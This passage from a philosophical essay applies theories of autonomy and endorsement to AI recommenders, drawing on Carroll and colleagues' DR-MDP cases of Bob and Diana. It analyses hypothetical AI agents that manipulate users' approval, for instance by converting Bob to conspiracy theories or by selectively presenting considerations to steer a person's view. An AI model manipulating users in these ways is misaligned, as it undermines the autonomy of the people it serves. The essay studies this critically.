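Watson's own account separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing it. His values are the principles and aims he would put forward, when calm and not deceiving himself, as part of a good and defensible life. Watson adds that people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, not which desires they want to act on.

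This account helps with the case of the woman who despises herself for enjoying rest. Her contempt is a second-order attitude, so it would outrank her enjoyment if we judged only by the order of her desires. But Watson points out that people can keep attitudes from their upbringing that they no longer think justified, such as a horror of divorce. If she wouldn't defend her contempt when calm, it isn't one of her values, and a chatbot that eased it would not be overriding her.

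Frankfurt answered Watson twice, as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In the 1980s he conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and compared such commitment to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different result. In 1992 he proposed that identifying with a desire means being satisfied with it, and that satisfaction is the absence of any inclination to change one's condition. Peeters thinks this fits badly with Frankfurt's view that people take an active part in forming their will. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects that the analysis still rests on people's attitudes towards their own desires.

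Both replies may explain when a person can reasonably stop questioning themselves, but neither protects that person from an agent that needs their approval. A faulty calculator can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the sum on it will never reveal the fault. Satisfaction is no safeguard either, because the agent has reason to produce it. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's interest moved over the years from the question of when a desire belongs to someone towards wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. If a recommender talked the converted Bob out of his remaining shame, it would make him more wholehearted.

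### Implanted approval

Michael Slote raised a more direct problem in *Understanding Free Will* (1980). In his example, Robert is torn between two desires, and a hypnotist secretly gives him a second-order volition in favour of one of them. Robert acts on it without suspecting where his new decisiveness came from. Watson takes up the point in the introduction to his collection and asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He concedes in a footnote that Slote's point applies equally to his own account, since someone could implant values too.

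*The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) discusses a later case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests, and does no more than she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has a team work out which values drive Ann, implant them in Beth and erase her competing values. Both women now fully support their way of life when they reflect on it. Beth meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Ann does, yet she doesn't seem responsible for what she does, at least at first.

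Some philosophers accept that Beth is responsible, and Frankfurt is close to this view. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt rejects Aristotle's idea that people are responsible for their characters because they helped form them. For Frankfurt, people become responsible by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused those attitudes: "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves".

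This is less harsh than it sounds, because Beth has to live her life from where she is now, and treating her devotion to her students as a symptom would wrong her a second time. But it doesn't follow that the dean did nothing wrong. A footnote to Frankfurt's 1971 essay describes a light with two switches, either of which turns it on. Two people flick them at the same moment, neither aware of the other, and each is fully responsible for the light going on. Frankfurt thinks a willing addict and someone who deliberately made him an addict could likewise both be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

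By the same reasoning, owning an approval is different from giving permission. Influenced Bob's approval may be entirely his own, and he may be answerable for what he does with his new beliefs. The recommender still had no permission to convert him, because only natural Bob could have given it, and he would have refused. So even if Frankfurt is right about what makes a desire someone's own, that does not make endorsement manipulation acceptable.

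### How the approval came about

If Ann and Beth differ only in their pasts, perhaps autonomy depends partly on a person's past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) distinguishes theories in which autonomy depends only on whether someone's present attitudes fit together from theories, such as John Christman's and Mele's, in which it also depends on the reasoning behind those attitudes.

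Christman proposed a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it, provided that nothing was inhibiting their ability to reflect on themselves. In the five-step example, the test correctly implies that Q isn't autonomous, because someone with P would have resisted if they had seen that the agent's jokes were a campaign to stop them caring about their attention span.

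The test's implications are less clear for the ten-point scale, where the agent moves people one point at a time. People can attend to each move and still not resist it, so the result depends on the proviso about inhibited reflection. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is very hard to say which influences spoil someone's reasoning without relying on the notion of self-government that the theory is supposed to explain.

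Mele's account concerns whether an influence bypasses a person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their own values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these capacities in describing this family of views. The dean's team plainly bypassed Beth's capacities. Someone who had argued her into caring more about teaching would have used them.

An AI agent may be able to change what a person endorses without bypassing their reasoning. Suppose there are a hundred sound considerations about attention spans, of which sixty support P and forty support Q, and the agent mentions only the forty. The person reasons well about each one and comes to favor Q, but the agent selected those considerations because they would lead to Q.

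A designer could forbid such selection, but teachers and friends also choose what to mention. The agent's reason for choosing seems to be the problem, and that is a fact about the agent, not about the person's reasoning. Some philosophers therefore add a condition that rules out covert control by others. This fits Matheson's observation that if the team had only removed a few of Beth's childhood memories, and she then sent someone a rude email, she might well be responsible for it. Interference with her brain is therefore not enough to excuse her, though being controlled by someone else might be.

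Matheson finds the condition ad hoc because its main purpose is to deliver the desired verdict. He also argues that someone could lack responsibility in the same way if a force with no intentions had done what the dean did. These are serious problems for a theory of responsibility, but they matter less to someone writing a rule for AI systems, who needs to know what a system may do, not whether people changed by such forces are responsible.

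The intentionless force is still relevant to the designer because a recommender may be one. If a company keeps whichever version gets the best survey answers, nobody intends to change how users judge themselves, and the software may have no intentions at all. A condition that requires a scheming manipulator would exclude this case. The definition of endorsement manipulation can include it because it refers to the system's score, not to anyone's intentions.

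### When sincere acceptance is not enough

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Ronald Dworkin argues that a state does not make someone's life better by forcing them to live in a way they see no value in. If it made an atheist pray, the prayers would do him no good unless he came to endorse them. His endorsement would not count, however, if the means used to secure it left him less able to reflect on the merits of the change. A threat of punishment damages judgment in this way, even if the resulting conversion is sincere.

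Dworkin's condition has an advantage over any test based on the person's approval, because an agent cannot meet it by making them approve more strongly. A designer could also roughly check it by asking the person, before and after the shift from P to Q, to give the best case for protecting their attention span. If they gave a good one before and can now only repeat that such worries are snobbish, the agent has probably damaged their ability to think about the issue.

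The condition is easy to apply to threats and drugs but much harder to apply to persuasion, as Bob's case shows. As a conspiracy theorist, he may read for ten hours a week, question every official statement and argue much better than he used to. By many measures he reflects more than before. Anyone who says he reflects worse has to say that he distrusts the wrong sources, which is a judgment about his beliefs as much as his abilities.

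In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process imposed against their wishes converts each to the other's view, and in time both sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls thinks imposing the process is still forbidden, because later acceptance is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting for someone else's good. That person's reason or will must also have evidently failed, and the action must fit what is known of their more settled aims.

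The two people end up with each other's original beliefs, so nobody can defend the process by saying that it leads people to the better view. If it improved one of them, it harmed the other, yet both are equally content. Whatever is wrong with the process must therefore lie in what was done to them.

But Rawls stipulates that the process goes against their wishes, and an agent that manipulates endorsement changes those wishes first. Suppose it spends a month making both people curious about conversion, so that they ask for it. To condemn this as well, we have to say that their earlier wishes count and their later ones don't, which is what the case was supposed to help explain. The exception for people whose reason or will has failed is also risky when an agent applies it. A trainer could cite Diana's tiredness as a failure of will, and a recommender could treat anyone's repeated refusals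 the same way.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana's case tests whether these accounts discount too much, because an agent produces her approval too. She wants nudges only once she is energised, and a nudge energises her. If an approval didn't count whenever an agent had produced it, energised Diana's opinion would count for as little as influenced Bob's.

Carroll and colleagues use these two cases to argue that even if every such case has one correct answer, the mathematical structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it. Suppose the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and imagine a single environment that begins at random in one case or the other. Because the two cases share the same structure and numbers, an objective based only on those will lead to the same choice in both, which will be wrong in one of them.

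The eight objectives they compare support this. When Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired, an AI optimising either real-time reward or final reward (which scores everything by the person's last cognitive state) converts him and nudges her. Under five other objectives, it leaves both alone. The eighth scores everything by the preferences of a cognitive state that the designer chooses. It can treat Bob and Diana differently, but only because the designer has already decided to trust natural Bob and energised Diana.

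The intuition about Diana is weaker than the argument implies. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate nudging her as hard to assess and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. But the argument would work with any two cases that have the same structure and opposite right answers.

Carroll and colleagues argue that in practice nobody could elicit and represent everything relevant to the right answer, and that techniques for learning rewards could easily produce similar numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment. This is their answer to the possible objection that the model is too sparse and should include all of that information. Their claim is therefore more about what designers can expect to have than about what a perfect description would contain.

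Adding second-order preferences is the obvious way to enrich the model. Suppose tired Diana would like to become someone who enjoys exercise, and assigns a one-off 400 to the change, while natural Bob assigns −400 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. These figures are invented for illustration. Without them, tired Diana and natural Bob both value three steps of influence at −300 and inaction at 30. With them, the totals are:

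| Who evaluates | Constant influence | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −300 + 400 = 100 | 30 |
| Natural Bob | −300 − 400 = −700 | 30 |
| Natural Bob after the recommender has made him welcome conversion | −300 + 400 = 100 | 30 |

The extra term separates Diana from Bob only until the recommender changes Bob's value for it. Like Beth and Ann, they then have different histories but matching preferences at every level in the model, including the new one.

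A designer could also consider the history, and discount any preference that the system produced. That would discount Bob's new 400, but also energised Diana's wish for nudges, which her trainer produced. To keep hers and reject his, the designer needs a further reason, perhaps that exercise clears her head while the videos feed his suspicions. This is plausible, but it is the designer's judgment, not Diana's or Bob's.

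### Who decides which influences are legitimate

Every account so far needs a way to decide which ways of changing a person are legitimate. The decision could rest on the person's own preferences about how their preferences change (preference-change preferences), but an agent that can shift other second-order preferences can probably shift these too, which restarts the regress of incentives. An outside standard would stop the regress, because the agent can't alter the standard by influencing the person, but it would also let someone else's judgment override the person's own.

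One argument for letting each person decide what makes their endorsement count is that people differ so much. A smoker may ask a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her. A novice may enter a monastery because the discipline will wear down her self-will. Both have chosen methods that work partly by bypassing their critical judgment, so their later contentment wouldn't count under a standard that always required calm reflection. Franklin and colleagues' point about people who trust their emotional moments more than their calm ones also applies here. It seems arrogant to tell such people they are mistaken about which of their own states to trust.

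The smoker's case is acceptable because she chose the method before it began to affect her. A designer could generalise this by using the preferences people held about such methods before they first used the system. That record has the drawbacks of any frozen record, and it doesn't exist for everyone. A child who grows up with an AI tutor has no considered preferences from before the tutor arrived, so the designer has to rely on parents or on some general view of how children should develop.

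People already rely on outside standards wherever consent is easy to corrupt, which supports using one here. A surgeon can't rely on a consent form signed by a sedated patient, even if the patient signed it willingly. In English law, someone who signs a contract under duress can escape it, or choose to affirm it once the pressure has ended. The law determines when the person's choice counts, but leaves the choice to them, whether or not the contract was a good one. With AI systems, it is hard to know when the pressure has ended, because the agent's influence may persist in the person's second-order preferences.

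An outside standard can also block changes that people have every right to make. John Stuart Mill argued that people have so often been wrong about what is good that they should stay free to revise their views. A standard written today will contain unnoticed mistakes. Ellie House, the journalist who realised she was bisexual after months of recommendations, was glad of them. A British broadcaster in the 1950s would have considered the recommendations corrupting and her gladness a sign of how corrupted she was. Preventing the change would have harmed her, even though she would never have known what she had missed.

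Writing a standard down can also do harm. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how metrics narrow people's attention to what is measured, so that a student comes to care about grades and forgets about curiosity. If Diana's trainer defined a legitimate change as one that raises her daily step count, she might gradually stop noticing whether she enjoys moving at all. A human trainer might see this and change course, but optimising a written definition gives a system no incentive to check for anything the definition left out.

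Some outside standards also assume a doubtful picture of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist philosophers typically reject accounts, such as Kant's, in which a "pure" self makes choices untouched by its particular circumstances, and they criticise that self as "atomistic". A standard built on that picture might treat any approval formed through dependence on others as suspect, including many that people learn from those who love them.

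An outside standard is harder to shift than one user's preferences, but an agent could still shift it, because it depends on people's opinions. A chatbot with a hundred million users also talks to regulators, ethicists and its own designers. If it made most people think that worries about attention spans are snobbish, the standard would probably change to match within a few years.

Even a rule that defers to the person has to specify which of their preferences count and when. The person can't settle this themselves, because natural Bob and influenced Bob would give different answers. Someone else has to choose, so every rule contains some outside judgment, though a designer can control how much. A thick standard would count conspiracy theories as bad for people, which protects Bob well but makes the designer a judge of his beliefs. A thin one would rule out only certain ways of getting approval,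 such as choosing what to tell people by whether it makes them more likely to consent.

Under the thin standard, the agent's campaign against P would be wrong whether or not attention spans matter. If the person adopted Q after talking to friends who had nothing to gain, their approval of short clips would count. The standard wouldn't settle Diana's case, since her trainer isn't nudging her to win her approval. Whether the trainer should disturb her when she is tired would still depend on how much weight her wish to be left alone deserves.
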